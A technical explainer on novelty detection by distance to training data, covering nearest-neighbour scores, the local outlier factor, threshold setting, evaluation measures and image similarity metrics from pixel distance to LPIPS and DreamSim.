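# Novelty detection by distance to training data: choosing a metric and computing it at scale

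## Measuring novelty as distance from the training set

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new input to a trained model resembles the model's training data. It is usually applied to image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, with no option for "none of these". A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will therefore assign a photograph of a house number to one of the ten, often with high confidence. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, connect this with the closed-set assumption, the practice of building and testing models as though every future input will come from the same distribution as the training data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, trace the overconfidence to 2015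 work by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on confident predictions for unrecognisable images.

A detector can catch such inputs by storing the training examples, measuring how far each new input lies from them, and flagging the input if the distance is too large. This method doesn't use the classifier's confidence. A *familiar example* comes from the same distribution as the training data, and a *novel example* comes from outside it (papers usually write "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution", or ID and OOD). The stored examples form the *reference set*, which may contain the images themselves or feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the images. The *novelty score* of an input is its distance from the reference set, and the detector classifies the input as novel if this score is above the *threshold*.

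In an experiment, researchers have to choose specific data to count as "outside the distribution." They usually choose a second dataset whose categories do not overlap with those of the training set, so a published result always covers only certain kinds of novelty.

Several research communities work on this problem under different names, and Salehi and colleagues sort them by what they assume about the training set. Anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal examples among the normal ones. Novelty detection in the narrow sense starts from a clean training set and treats it as a single class. Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection keep the class labels and also require the model to classify familiar inputs correctly. For a distance rule, the important difference is whether the training set is clean, because a single abnormal example can make a nearby novel input look familiar.

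### What counts as a distance

A metric is a rule $d$ that assigns a number to every pair of examples, subject to a few conditions. The number is never negative, and it is zero only when the two examples are identical. A metric is also symmetric, so $d(x,y)=d(y,x)$, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, $d(x,z)\le d(x,y)+d(y,z)$, which means that going from $x$ to $z$ through $y$ is never shorter than going directly. Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared coordinate differences) and Manhattan distance (the sum of absolute coordinate differences) are both metrics.

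Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is useful but breaks two of the axioms. It is zero for vectors of different lengths that point the same way, and it violates the triangle inequality. Two vectors at right angles are 1 apart, yet a vector halfway between them is only 0.29 from each. This does little harm to a novelty score, which only has to be sortable. *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, 2000) explicitly allows nonmetric functions in its definition of an outlier, with text documents as the example. People in the field therefore use "metric" loosely, for any rule that compares two examples. The axioms matter more for speed, because many search methods use the triangle inequality to skip comparisons.

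### From a pair of examples to a whole set

A metric gives the distance between two examples, so a detector also needs a rule for comparing one example with thousands of others. Later work built on the definition by Knorr and Ng (1998) in *Algorithms for Mining Distance-Based Outliers in Large Datasets*, under which an object is a DB($p$, $D$)-outlier if at least a fraction $p$ of the dataset lies farther than $D$ from it. They tried the rule on statistics of National Hockey League players. Using games played, goals and shooting percentage from the 1996 data, with $p=0.997$ and $D=5$, they found Chris Osgood, a goalkeeper who took one shot in 50 games and scored on it. Another run found Alexander Mogilny, who was not extreme on any of the five statistics used and stood out only by their combination.

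The user has to supply both $p$ and $D$. Knorr and Ng expected some trial and error here, and they wanted a human expert to judge whether each outlier meant anything. Ramaswamy and colleagues thought $D$ too hard to guess, and they also disliked the bare yes or no, which gives no way to rank one outlier above another. They proposed to find the $k$-th nearest neighbour of each point, sort the points by the distance to it, and report the top few. In symbols, the score is

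$$r_k(x) = \text{the } k\text{-th smallest of } d(x,x_1),\dots,d(x,x_n),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the references. With $k=1$ this is the plain nearest-neighbour distance. The older rule is a special case in disguise: if an outlier may have at most $M$ objects within $D$, then a point is an outlier exactly when its $(M+1)$-th nearest object lies beyond $D$.

In *Fast Outlier Detection in High Dimensional Spaces* (2002), Angiulli and Pizzuti introduced a third variant, which adds up the distances to all $k$ nearest neighbours. Dividing the sum by $k$ gives the mean, which ranks examples in the same order but needs a different threshold, so a threshold set in one software package may not work in another. *Class KNNWeightOutlier*, a documentation page for the data-mining library ELKI, warns that ELKI's code reports the sum while other implementations may return the mean. Sun and colleagues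 compared the $k$-th distance with the mean of all $k$ distances on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and found the two about equally good. They favour the $k$-th distance because it has the stronger theoretical interpretation, as an estimate of density.

Another option is to keep only averages instead of the individual references. For a classifier with ten classes, we can compute the mean feature vector of each class and score a new input by its distance to the closest mean. This takes little compute and works if each class forms a roughly round cluster. The Mahalanobis distance relaxes the roundness requirement by dividing the distance along each direction by the data's spread in that direction. But if a class has two separate clusters, its mean falls in the empty space between them.

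A small example on the number line shows how these rules give different results. Suppose the references are 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 5.0. The first three form a cluster, and the last is an outlier, perhaps a mislabelled image. The queries are 1.3, in the middle of the cluster; 2.2, just outside it; and 5.1, beside the outlier. The last row of the table shows the local outlier factor, which the next part explains.

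| Scoring rule | Query 1.3 | Query 2.2 | Query 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour ($k=1$) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Second-nearest neighbour ($k=2$) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Mean of the two nearest | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| Distance to the mean of all references (2.175) | 0.875 | 0.025 | 2.925 |
| Local outlier factor ($k=2$) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.1 |

With $k=1$, the query beside the stray gets the same score as the query inside the cluster. Using $k=2$ fixes this, since the second neighbour of 5.1 is at 1.5. The mean distance to the two nearest neighbours also separates the queries, although the tiny distance to the stray halves the score of 5.1. Distance to the overall mean gives the lowest novelty score to 2.2, where there are no references, because the stray has shifted the mean out of the cluster.

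But $k$ can also be too large. With $k=4$, the query 1.3 counts the stray as a neighbour, and its score rises to 3.7, close to the 4.1 for the query 5.1. So $k$ should be larger than the number of strays likely to occur together but smaller than the smallest genuine cluster. Nobody knows either number in advance for a large image collection, so in practice people choose $k$ by validation. Sun and colleagues chose $k=50$ for a dataset of ten classes and 50,000 images, and $k=1{,}000$ for ImageNet.

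### The local outlier factor

All the neighbour rules above apply one threshold everywhere, which causes trouble when some familiar regions are crowded and others sparse. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) gives a two-dimensional example with 502 points, of which 400 form a loose cluster and 100 form a tight one. One of the two remaining points lies far from everything, and any distance rule will find it. The other sits just outside the tight cluster, at a distance that is large for that cluster but smaller than the ordinary gap between neighbours in the loose one. No choice of $p$ and $D$ in Knorr and Ng's rule flags this second point without also flagging many members of the loose cluster. If $D$ is smaller than the point's distance to the tight cluster, the point has no neighbours within $D$, but neither does any member of the loose cluster. If $D$ is larger, any setting that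 still flags the point also flags many loose-cluster members.

Their remedy is to compare the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. The calculation goes as follows. Let $k\text{-dist}(o)$ be the distance from a reference $o$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The *reachability distance* of a point $x$ from $o$ is

$$\text{reach}_k(x,o)=\max\{k\text{-dist}(o),\ d(x,o)\},$$

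so it equals the true distance when $x$ is far from $o$, and it never drops below $o$'s own typical spacing. The purpose of this floor is to smooth out chance fluctuations among points that are very close together. Next, average the reachability distances from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours and take the inverse. This is the *local reachability density* of $x$, written $\text{lrd}(x)$. The local outlier factor is then the average density of the neighbours divided by the density at $x$:

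$$\text{LOF}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\text{lrd}(o)}{\text{lrd}(x)},$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of $k$ nearest neighbours. (With ties the set can hold more than $k$ points, and the average runs over all of them.)

With $k=2$, the neighbours of the query 5.1 in the table are the stray reference at 5.0 and the reference at 1.5. The query is only 0.1 from the stray, but the stray is 3.8 from its own second neighbour, so the reachability distance from the query to the stray is 3.8. The reachability distance to 1.5 is 3.6. These average 3.7, which gives the query a density of about 0.27. The stray has nearly the same density, while the reference at 1.5 has a density of 2.5. The neighbours' average density is 1.39, and its ratio to the query's density is 5.1. This ratio matches the query's position by coincidence.

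The factor stays close to 1 for points deep inside a cluster, meaning points whose neighbours, and whose neighbours' neighbours, all belong to the same cluster. Breunig and colleagues prove that if the largest reachability distance in the cluster exceeds the smallest by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the factor for such a point lies between $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If the largest distance is 20% greater than the smallest, the factor lies between 0.83 and 1.2, however tight or loose the cluster is overall. The paper gives separate, more complicated bounds for points at the edge of a cluster.

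The correction can also give a factor near 1 to an input among a few scattered training points, because its neighbours are just as isolated as it is. This is desirable if the sparse regions of the training data contain real but rare cases, but not if they contain bad data.

### Neighbour distance as an upside-down density

The $k$-th neighbour distance looks like an arbitrary score, but it is closely related to probability density. Suppose the reference set holds $n$ independent draws from a distribution whose density near the point $x$ is $p$. In $m$ dimensions, a ball of radius $r$ has volume $V_m r^m$, where $V_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (2 on a line, $\pi$ in the plane). If the ball is small enough for the density to be roughly constant inside it, the expected number of references in it is $n\,p\,V_m r^m$. The $k$-th neighbour sits about where this number reaches $k$, so

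$$r_k(x)\approx\left(\frac{k}{n\,p\,V_m}\right)^{1/m}.$$

For example, spread 1,000 references evenly over an interval of length 10, so that $p=0.1$. With $k=10$ the formula gives a radius of $10/(1000\times0.1\times2)=0.05$.

Solving for $p$ turns the distance into a density estimate, $\hat p = k/(n\,V_m r_k^m)$. Sun and colleagues use this form with $m-1$ in place of $m$, because they first divide each feature vector by its length. This puts the vectors on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the space around it. For the estimate to be accurate, the ball of radius $r_k$ has to be small enough that the density inside it is nearly constant, so $k/n$ should be small, but $k$ has to be large enough for the count to be stable. Random variation in a count of $k$ is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its size, roughly 10% for $k=100$ and 100% for $k=1$.

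The formula also depends on $k$ and $n$ only through their ratio, so if the reference set shrinks by some factor, $k$ should shrink by the same factor to cover the same neighbourhood. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the best $k$ was 1,000 with the full reference set and 10 with a random 1% of it, which matches the formula.

Because of the exponent $1/m$, the distance to the neighbours changes little with density when $m$ is large. In ten dimensions, halving that distance takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many references, and in a region ten times sparser than its surroundings the distance is only 1.26 times as large. Here $m$ is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary around the point, and it can be far smaller than the number of coordinates.

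For fixed $k$ and $n$, then, a cut on distance is a cut on estimated density. Is low density the right thing to look for? Sun and colleagues show that it is under one assumption: novel examples are equally likely to turn up anywhere that the familiar density is low, and never turn up where it is high. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of novel inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is familiar is

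$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}+\varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}},$$

with $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ the familiar and novel densities at that point. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is a constant, the expression rises with $p_{\text{in}}$ and so falls as the neighbour distance grows. Thresholding the distance therefore gives the same decisions as thresholding this probability, with the densities replaced by their estimates.

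The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that novel examples are equally likely anywhere. The rule misses novel examples that fall in a region crowded with familiar ones. The assumption also depends on the coordinates, since taking the logarithm of every coordinate makes an even spread uneven. So the theorem justifies using neighbour distances within a given representation, but it doesn't show whether that representation is a good one.

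### Setting the threshold from familiar data

A detector's threshold can be set using only familiar examples, which helps because a sample of the novel inputs it will meet is rarely available. These examples must not be in the reference set. If 1,000 of them are scored and sorted in ascending order, setting the threshold at the 950th score accepts 95% of them. The detector will then wrongly flag about 5% of future familiar inputs, give or take 0.7 percentage points because the sample is finite. This procedure does not limit how many novel inputs the detector accepts.

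If the threshold is set by scoring the training examples against the reference set that contains them, instead of scoring a held-out set, it will be too low, because each example counts itself as its nearest neighbour, at distance zero. With $k=1$, every score is zero, so the threshold is zero and the detector flags every new input that is not an exact copy of a training example. With larger $k$, the error is harder to notice. In the four-reference example with $k=2$, the correct scores of the references are 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 and 3.8, but they become 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.5 if each reference counts itself. The threshold then comes from distances to first neighbours, while a new query, which has no copy of itself in the set, is scored by the distance to its second neighbour.

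Breunig and colleagues exclude a point from its own neighbours, which avoids counting its zero distance to itself. Software doesn't always do this. ELKI excludes the point when computing the sum-of-distances score, but according to its documentation, the pseudocode of the $k$-th-neighbour method includes it, as does an ordinary database query, which returns every stored object, including the one used as the query. So $k=5$ in a program that counts the point is equivalent to $k=4$ in one that doesn't. Exact duplicates in the training data still produce zero distances even when the code excludes the point itself.

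Leaving each point out of its own neighbourhood removes one bias, but another can remain if the distances are between neural network features. The network was fitted to the training images, so their features may lie closer together than those of fresh images of the same kind. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) set the threshold from the reference set's own neighbour distances, aiming to reject 1% of familiar radar images. Across four networks and three values of $k$, the detector rejected between 1.0% and 1.7% of fresh ones. The excess is in the direction this bias would produce and is small in absolute terms, but the fresh images also showed their targets from a slightly different elevation, which could account for some of it.

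### Measuring how well a detector works

Evaluation does need novel examples. The usual measure is FPR95, the share of novel examples the detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate". In this literature "positive" means familiar rather than flagged as novel, so a false positive is a novel example that the detector accepts.

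AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel example scores as more novel than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose four familiar examples score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and two novel ones score 0.25 and 0.5. The first novel example scores higher than two of the four familiar ones and the second scores higher than all four, so the AUROC is 6 out of 8, or 75%.

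FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently, because FPR95 depends on a single threshold in the tail of the familiar scores, while AUROC averages over all thresholds. Sun and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10, applied several scoring rules to its features, and averaged the results over five sets of novel images. The local outlier factor had an FPR95 of 40.1% and an AUROC of 93.5%. A rule based on principal component analysis, which flags unusual values along the directions where the training data hardly vary, had a slightly better FPR95 of 37.3% but a much worse AUROC of 83.1%.

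The plain $k$-th neighbour distance beat both in that comparison, with 11.1% and 97.9%. This is a little surprising given the case for the local outlier factor. The choice of $k$ cannot explain the gap, because both neighbour rules used $k = 50$, and the paper offers no explanation. Perhaps training had already made the classes about equally compact, so correcting for uneven density mostly added noise. The result covers only one network and one training set, so it does not show that local density never helps.

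When novel inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its FPR95 is good. For example, if 1% of 10,000 inputs are novel, a detector with an FPR95 of 11% catches 89 of the 100 novel inputs but also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Fewer than one in six of its alarms is correct.

A classifier can also be right about an input that the detector correctly flags as novel. Rainey and colleagues trained their networks on simulated radar images with heavy noise added, then tested them on similar images without the noise. For one network, the detector flagged 891 of 1,345 noise-free images as novel, but the network still classified 98.2% of the flagged images correctly. When tested on real radar images, the detector passed 939 as familiar, and the same network misclassified nearly a quarter of them. Distance from the training set measures how unfamiliar an input is, which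 is only loosely related to whether the classifier gets it wrong.

### The two open choices

Every rule so far takes the distance $d$ as given, but the results depend heavily on it, as the hockey example shows. Shooting percentage entered the calculation as a number up to 100, so Osgood's single goal put him far from everyone else. As a fraction between 0 and 1, the same statistic would have almost no effect compared with games played. Knorr and Ng used statistics rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for the search that found Mogilny. Choosing a distance is harder for images, which have no obvious list of attributes to rescale. Salehi and colleagues point out that an image can be close to the others in raw pixels but far from them in the features of a neural network, and they count the choice of distance among the basic challenges of the field.

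The other choice is how to find the neighbours. Angiulli, Basta and Pizzuti (2006) observe that early work mostly searched for outliers inside a fixed dataset. Knorr and Ng's simple algorithms for this task take time proportional to the square of the number of objects. Judging one new input takes less computation, but the direct method still computes a distance to every member of the reference set for each new input.

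## Comparing images by pixels and by human judgement

The simplest way to compare two images is to line up their pixels and take the Euclidean distance between the two lists of brightness values. If $x$ and $y$ are greyscale images with $N$ pixels each, and brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the distance is

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2}.$$

Colour images have three values per pixel, and the sum includes all of them. Image-processing papers often report the mean squared error or the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead. Both are rescalings of this sum, so they give the same nearest neighbour.

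Euclidean distance compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position. Shuffling the pixels of every image in a dataset in the same way would turn the pictures into noise but leave every distance unchanged. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, say this assumes that pixels are independent of one another. Their example is blurring, which looks like a large change to a person but produces only a small Euclidean distance.

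### Hard cases for pixel distance

The example picture is 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and shows a dark square (brightness 0.2, 100 pixels wide) on a lighter background (brightness 0.7). The table gives the distance between this picture and several altered copies.

| Change | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
| A defect of 20 by 20 pixels appears in the background, as dark as the square | 10 |
| The square moves sideways by 10 pixels | 22 |
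| The square moves sideways by 50 pixels | 50 |
| The square disappears | 50 |
| Every pixel becomes 0.1 brighter | 100 |
| The background changes from 0.7 to 0.9 | 199 |

This order is close to backwards for most purposes. Moving the square by half its width produces the same pixel distance as removing it, and a mild brightening produces ten times the distance that the defect does. Even a brightening of 0.01, which hardly anyone would see, produces as large a distance as the defect.

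A bigger reference set helps, because the detector only needs a few references that match the new image in position and lighting. But covering every combination of ten brightness levels, twenty horizontal positions and twenty vertical positions takes 4,000 pictures of one object against one background. This may be practical on a production line with a fixed camera and lamps, but impractical for holiday photographs.

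Fine stripes are the worst case. Let $x$ consist of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, and shift it sideways by one pixel, wrapping the column that leaves one edge round to the other. Every pixel switches between black and white, so the distance between $x$ and the shifted image is $\sqrt N$, the largest possible on this scale. A blank grey image differs from $x$ by only 0.5 at each pixel, so its distance from $x$ is $\sqrt N/2$. For a 32 by 32 image, the two distances are 32 and 16. A detector with $x$ as its only training image would therefore rate the shifted stripes as more novel than the blank image.

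The blank grey image is the average of the two striped ones, so it is exactly halfway between them. If a distance depends only on the difference image $x-y$, and doubles when the difference doubles, then the grey image is half as far from the original stripes as the shifted stripes are. Reweighting the pixel differences therefore cannot reverse the order.

### Pixel distance as a novelty score

Sarafijanovic-Djukic and Davis (2020), in *Fast Distance-based Anomaly Detection in Images Using an Inception-like Autoencoder*, tested pixel distance as a novelty score. They treated one class of a labelled dataset as familiar and all others as novel, stored the familiar class's training images, and scored each test image by its squared distance to the nearest stored one. They repeated this for each class and averaged the AUROC.

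The average was 94.7% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 91.4% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), but only 59.6% on CIFAR-10 and 60.2% on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100. The first two datasets show a single centred object on a black background, so most of the hard cases in the table rarely arise. CIFAR photographs vary in position, lighting and background, and pixel distance is not much better than guessing on them.

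The distances in this test were slightly approximate, because the detector compressed the stored images to save time, but that probably doesn't explain the poor result. Sarafijanovic-Djukic and Davis also compared exact and approximate distances on features from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. The exact distances did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 (68.3% against 69.6%). When they used the rebuilding error as the score, which is a pixel distance between an image and its reconstruction, the same network's result on CIFAR-10 fell to 55.3%.

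### Allowing for small movements

*Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (Simard, Le Cun and Denker, early 1990s) proposed a distance that ignores small shifts and rotations. As an image slowly rotates, its list of pixel values traces a curve in the space of all images. With several transformations at once (two directions of shift, rotation, scaling), the curve becomes a surface. The natural distance between two images would be the shortest gap between their surfaces, but these surfaces generally have no formula, and a search for the closest points can get stuck in a local minimum. In the paper's example, a "3" moves upwards and the pixel at the top middle goes from black to white three times as the strokes pass over it.

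Their solution is to replace each surface by its tangent plane, the flat surface that touches it at the original image. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each transformation, apply a tiny amount of it to the image, subtract the original, and divide by the amount. The result is a tangent vector, with one number per pixel.
2. Put the tangent vectors of $x$ into the columns of a matrix $T_x$, and those of $y$ into $T_y$.
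3. Find the amounts $a$ and $b$ that bring the two planes closest together.

The tangent distance is the gap that remains:

$$d_T(x,y)=\min_{a,b}\ \lVert (x+T_x a)-(y+T_y b)\rVert .$$

Step 3 is an ordinary least-squares problem, so local minima are no longer a concern. However, the plane approximates the surface well only for movements that are small compared with the details of the image. The user also has to list the harmless transformations in advance, and combinations of shifts and rotations can't account for a new background.

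Tangent distance also fails on the stripes. If the program estimates the effect of a sideways shift by comparing each pixel's left and right neighbours, it finds no change, because in one-pixel stripes those neighbours are always equal. The tangent vector is then zero, and the tangent distance equals the Euclidean distance. If the program compares each pixel with only one neighbour, the tangent line through the original also passes through the blank grey image and the shifted stripes, so all three count as identical.

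Tangent distance can also violate the triangle inequality. Li and Lu (2009) note that nonmetric image distances are hard to build into classifiers other than nearest-neighbour ones. They see an advantage here in the image Euclidean distance (IMED), which Wang, Zhang and Feng (2005), in *On the Euclidean distance of images*, had introduced. It keeps the Euclidean form but lets nearby pixels interact:

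$$d_I^2(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\sum_{i,j}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|P_i-P_j|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)(x_i-y_i)(x_j-y_j),$$

where $|P_i-P_j|$ is the distance between pixels $i$ and $j$ on the image grid and $\sigma$ sets how far the interaction reaches. Suppose a single white dot moves. The difference image contains $+1$ at the new position and $-1$ at the old one. If the two positions are close, their product enters the sum with a large weight and a minus sign, and it cancels part of the total. With $\sigma=1$, a move of one pixel costs 63% as much as a move of ten. Ordinary Euclidean distance charges the same for both.

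Apart from effects at the edges, IMED is the same as blurring both images slightly and then taking the ordinary Euclidean distance. A detector can therefore blur the reference images once and store them. With $\sigma=1$, the distance between the original and shifted stripes falls from $\sqrt N$ to about $0.12\sqrt N$, but the blank image is still closer to the original, at $0.06\sqrt N$. Blurring also hides fine cracks along with fine stripes. It doesn't reduce the effect of a uniform brightening of 0.1, so the distance in the example above remains 100.

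### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM), published by Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli in 2004, abandons the sum of pixel differences. It slides a small window over both images and compares statistics inside the window:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the mean brightnesses in the window, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ the variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, which is large when both images are bright and dark in the same places. The constants, usually $0.01^2$ and $0.03^2$ on the 0 to 1 scale, keep the fraction from becoming unstable in flat or dark windows. Identical windows score 1. The score for a pair of images is usually the average over all windows, and one minus that average serves as a distance.

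SSIM handles brightness changes much better than pixel distance does. If a window has a mean of 0.5 and every pixel gains 0.1, the variances and the covariance stay the same and the score only falls to 0.98. In a dark window with a mean of 0.05, the same change lowers the score to 0.60.

SSIM does not handle movement well, however. In a window with equal numbers of black and white stripes, the shifted stripes have a covariance of $-0.25$ with the original and score about $-1$. The blank grey image scores 0.004, so SSIM also rates it as more similar to the original than the shifted stripes are. Zhang and colleagues point out that SSIM was never meant for cases where geometric distortion is a large factor, although people often use it for them.

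SSIM has two other weaknesses for novelty detection. First, it reacts strongly to noise in flat regions. Two photographs of the same plain wall, each with independent sensor noise of standard deviation 0.03, score only about one third. Second, averaging hides small defects. With windows 11 pixels wide, the 20 by 20 defect touches about 900 of roughly a million windows, so even if SSIM fell to zero in all 900, the average would only drop from 1 to 0.999. Using the lowest window score instead would keep the defect visible, but one noisy patch of wall could then trigger a false alarm.

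### Distances fitted to human judgements

Each of these repairs relies on a guess about which differences matter. To build a perceptual metric, researchers instead collect people's judgements of similarity and choose the distance that agrees with them best.

For LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph next to two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, warps and compression, as well as the output of 96 small networks trained to rebuild damaged images. In other trials, the two copies came from real algorithms for tasks such as sharpening video. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, made about 484,000 judgements, taking roughly three seconds for each. The patches were small partly to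 keep attention on colour and texture rather than on what the picture showed.

To compute LPIPS, a program runs both patches through a network such as AlexNet, an early image classifier. Each layer of the network gives a grid of positions with a feature vector at each one. The program divides these vectors by their lengths, subtracts those at matching positions, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, and squares and adds the results. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers:

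$$d(x,y)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(\hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-\hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(y)\big)\big\rVert^2 .$$

$H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the grid at layer $l$, $\hat f^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the normalised feature vector at position $(h,w)$, and $\odot$ is coordinate-wise multiplication. In the standard version, training on the judgements sets only the weights $w_l$ (1,152 in total for AlexNet) and leaves the network unchanged. AlexNet agreed with 68.9% of judgements when these weights were all equal and 69.8% after they were fitted, so most of the benefit comes from the network.

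LPIPS compares textures and small details. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) wanted a metric that also responds to pose, layout and the number of objects. They made 100,000 triplets of images with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. All three images in a triplet came from the same prompt ("An image of a" followed by a category). People again chose which of two images was closer to the reference. After each of ten rounds of voting, Fu and colleagues dropped the triplets on which people had disagreed. The final 20,019 triplets had at least six votes each, all for the same image.

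DreamSim joins the feature vectors of three large networks into one and takes the cosine distance. Training adjusts less than 1% of the networks' parameters. For each triplet it applies the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\ 0.05-(d_{\text{rejected}}-d_{\text{chosen}})\big),$$

which vanishes once the image that people rejected is farther from the reference than the chosen one by at least 0.05.

| Distance | Agreement on distorted patches (Zhang and colleagues) | Agreement on generated images (Fu and colleagues) |
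|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 63.2% | 57.1% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 57.3% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 69.8% | 70.7% |
| DreamSim | not in this test | 96.2% |
| One person with the others | 73.9% | 100%, by selection |

Guessing gives 50% in both columns, but the columns are otherwise not comparable. The patches include many on which people disagree. If four out of five people prefer one copy, a metric that picks that copy scores 80%, while a typical person scores only $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$. A metric could therefore in principle beat the 73.9%. The generated images contain no such cases, because the voting removed them. Even a triplet on which 90% of all people would agree has only a 48% chance of getting seven identical votes. DreamSim's 96.2% therefore measures agreement on triplets that people find easy, though pixel distance and SSIM did poorly on them.

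Zhang and colleagues also tried training all of AlexNet, and not just the 1,152 weights. This raised agreement with human judgements from 78.7% to 80.6% on the kinds of distortion used in training, but lowered it from 65.3% to 64.3% on the output of real image-processing algorithms. The drop is small, but it is a concern for novelty detection, where the metric must always handle kinds of input that were not used to fit it.

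### Metrics of 2026 and stability

Newer work suggests that a metric may reach this sort of agreement without human labels. *JLD* (2026) presents a distance fitted without human judgements, except for a few settings chosen on rated images. On Zhang and colleagues' patches distorted by neural networks, it agreed with 82.1% of human choices, against 82.4% for LPIPS and 82.6% for DreamSim. The paper says that LPIPS and DreamSim were both trained on these patches, but Fu and colleagues say they trained DreamSim on their own generated images. Pixel distance already reaches 77.8% on the same patches in Zhang and colleagues' results, which leaves little room for metrics to differ. *A new Image Similarity Metric for a Perceptual and Transparent Geometric and Chromatic Assessment* (2026) presents a hand-built measure and claims that it agrees with people more closely than any other method without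 a neural network, with a result close to those of network-based methods.

Other researchers doubt that one number can capture similarity, since a red circle resembles a red square in colour but a blue circle in shape. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, asked people to compare images in one named respect at a time, such as colour, pose or lighting. They collected about a million judgements on some 24,000 triplets and trained a model that takes the respect as a text prompt. This would suit a detector whose owner knows that shape matters and lighting doesn't, but it helps less if nobody can say in advance how the novel images will differ. Their most accurate version processes both images together, so a detector would have to run the model once for every reference image. A less accurate version gives each image its own vector, which the detector can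 store. *CLPIPS* (2026) similarly retrains LPIPS on people's rankings for a specific task, on the grounds that general metrics still miss what particular tasks and users require.

A novelty score should also not jump when an image changes slightly. Pixel distance guarantees that it won't. If a disturbance moves an image by $\varepsilon$, then by the triangle inequality the distance to every reference, and therefore to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, changes by at most $\varepsilon$. A neural network gives no such guarantee unless someone builds one in, because it can amplify a tiny change, including one that an attacker has computed for that purpose. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues list separate lines of work that try to make perceptual metrics robust to shifts, attacks and arbitrary transformations.

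*LipSim* (2023) presents a perceptual metric with provable robustness. It uses networks that never move two images farther apart than they were as pixels, a property called 1-Lipschitz, so a bound on the pixel distance between two images also bounds the Euclidean distance between their feature vectors. But the guarantee depends on the size of the disturbance in pixels. Brightening the earlier example by 0.1 is a disturbance of size 100, ten times the defect, which makes the bound too loose to be of much use. Provable robustness therefore protects against faint noise and small attacks, but tolerance of lighting and movement still has to come from the training data or the design.

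### Whether human agreement is the right aim

Matching human judgement is a natural goal for a metric used in image compression, because people will look at the result. It is a less natural goal for novelty detection, because the changes people notice are not always the ones that matter. A hairline crack in a weld may matter a great deal even though most people would miss it, and a novelty detector on a security camera should ignore nightfall, which everyone notices.

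In the just-noticeable-difference test, a standard test of perceptual metrics, people briefly see an image and an altered copy and say whether they are the same. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) explains that a model ranks well on this test if it assigns small distances to the pairs people most often judge identical. The crack detector needs large distances for some of those pairs, so the test can favour models that are worse for inspection.

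People pay more attention to some parts of a picture than others, and a metric fitted to their judgements may do the same. Fu and colleagues replaced either the foreground or the background of images with random noise, and found that DreamSim's choices changed more often when the foreground was replaced. This sensitivity to the foreground helps if the background is irrelevant, as it often is in product photographs, but is harmful if the novelty is in the background, such as smoke rising behind a machine.

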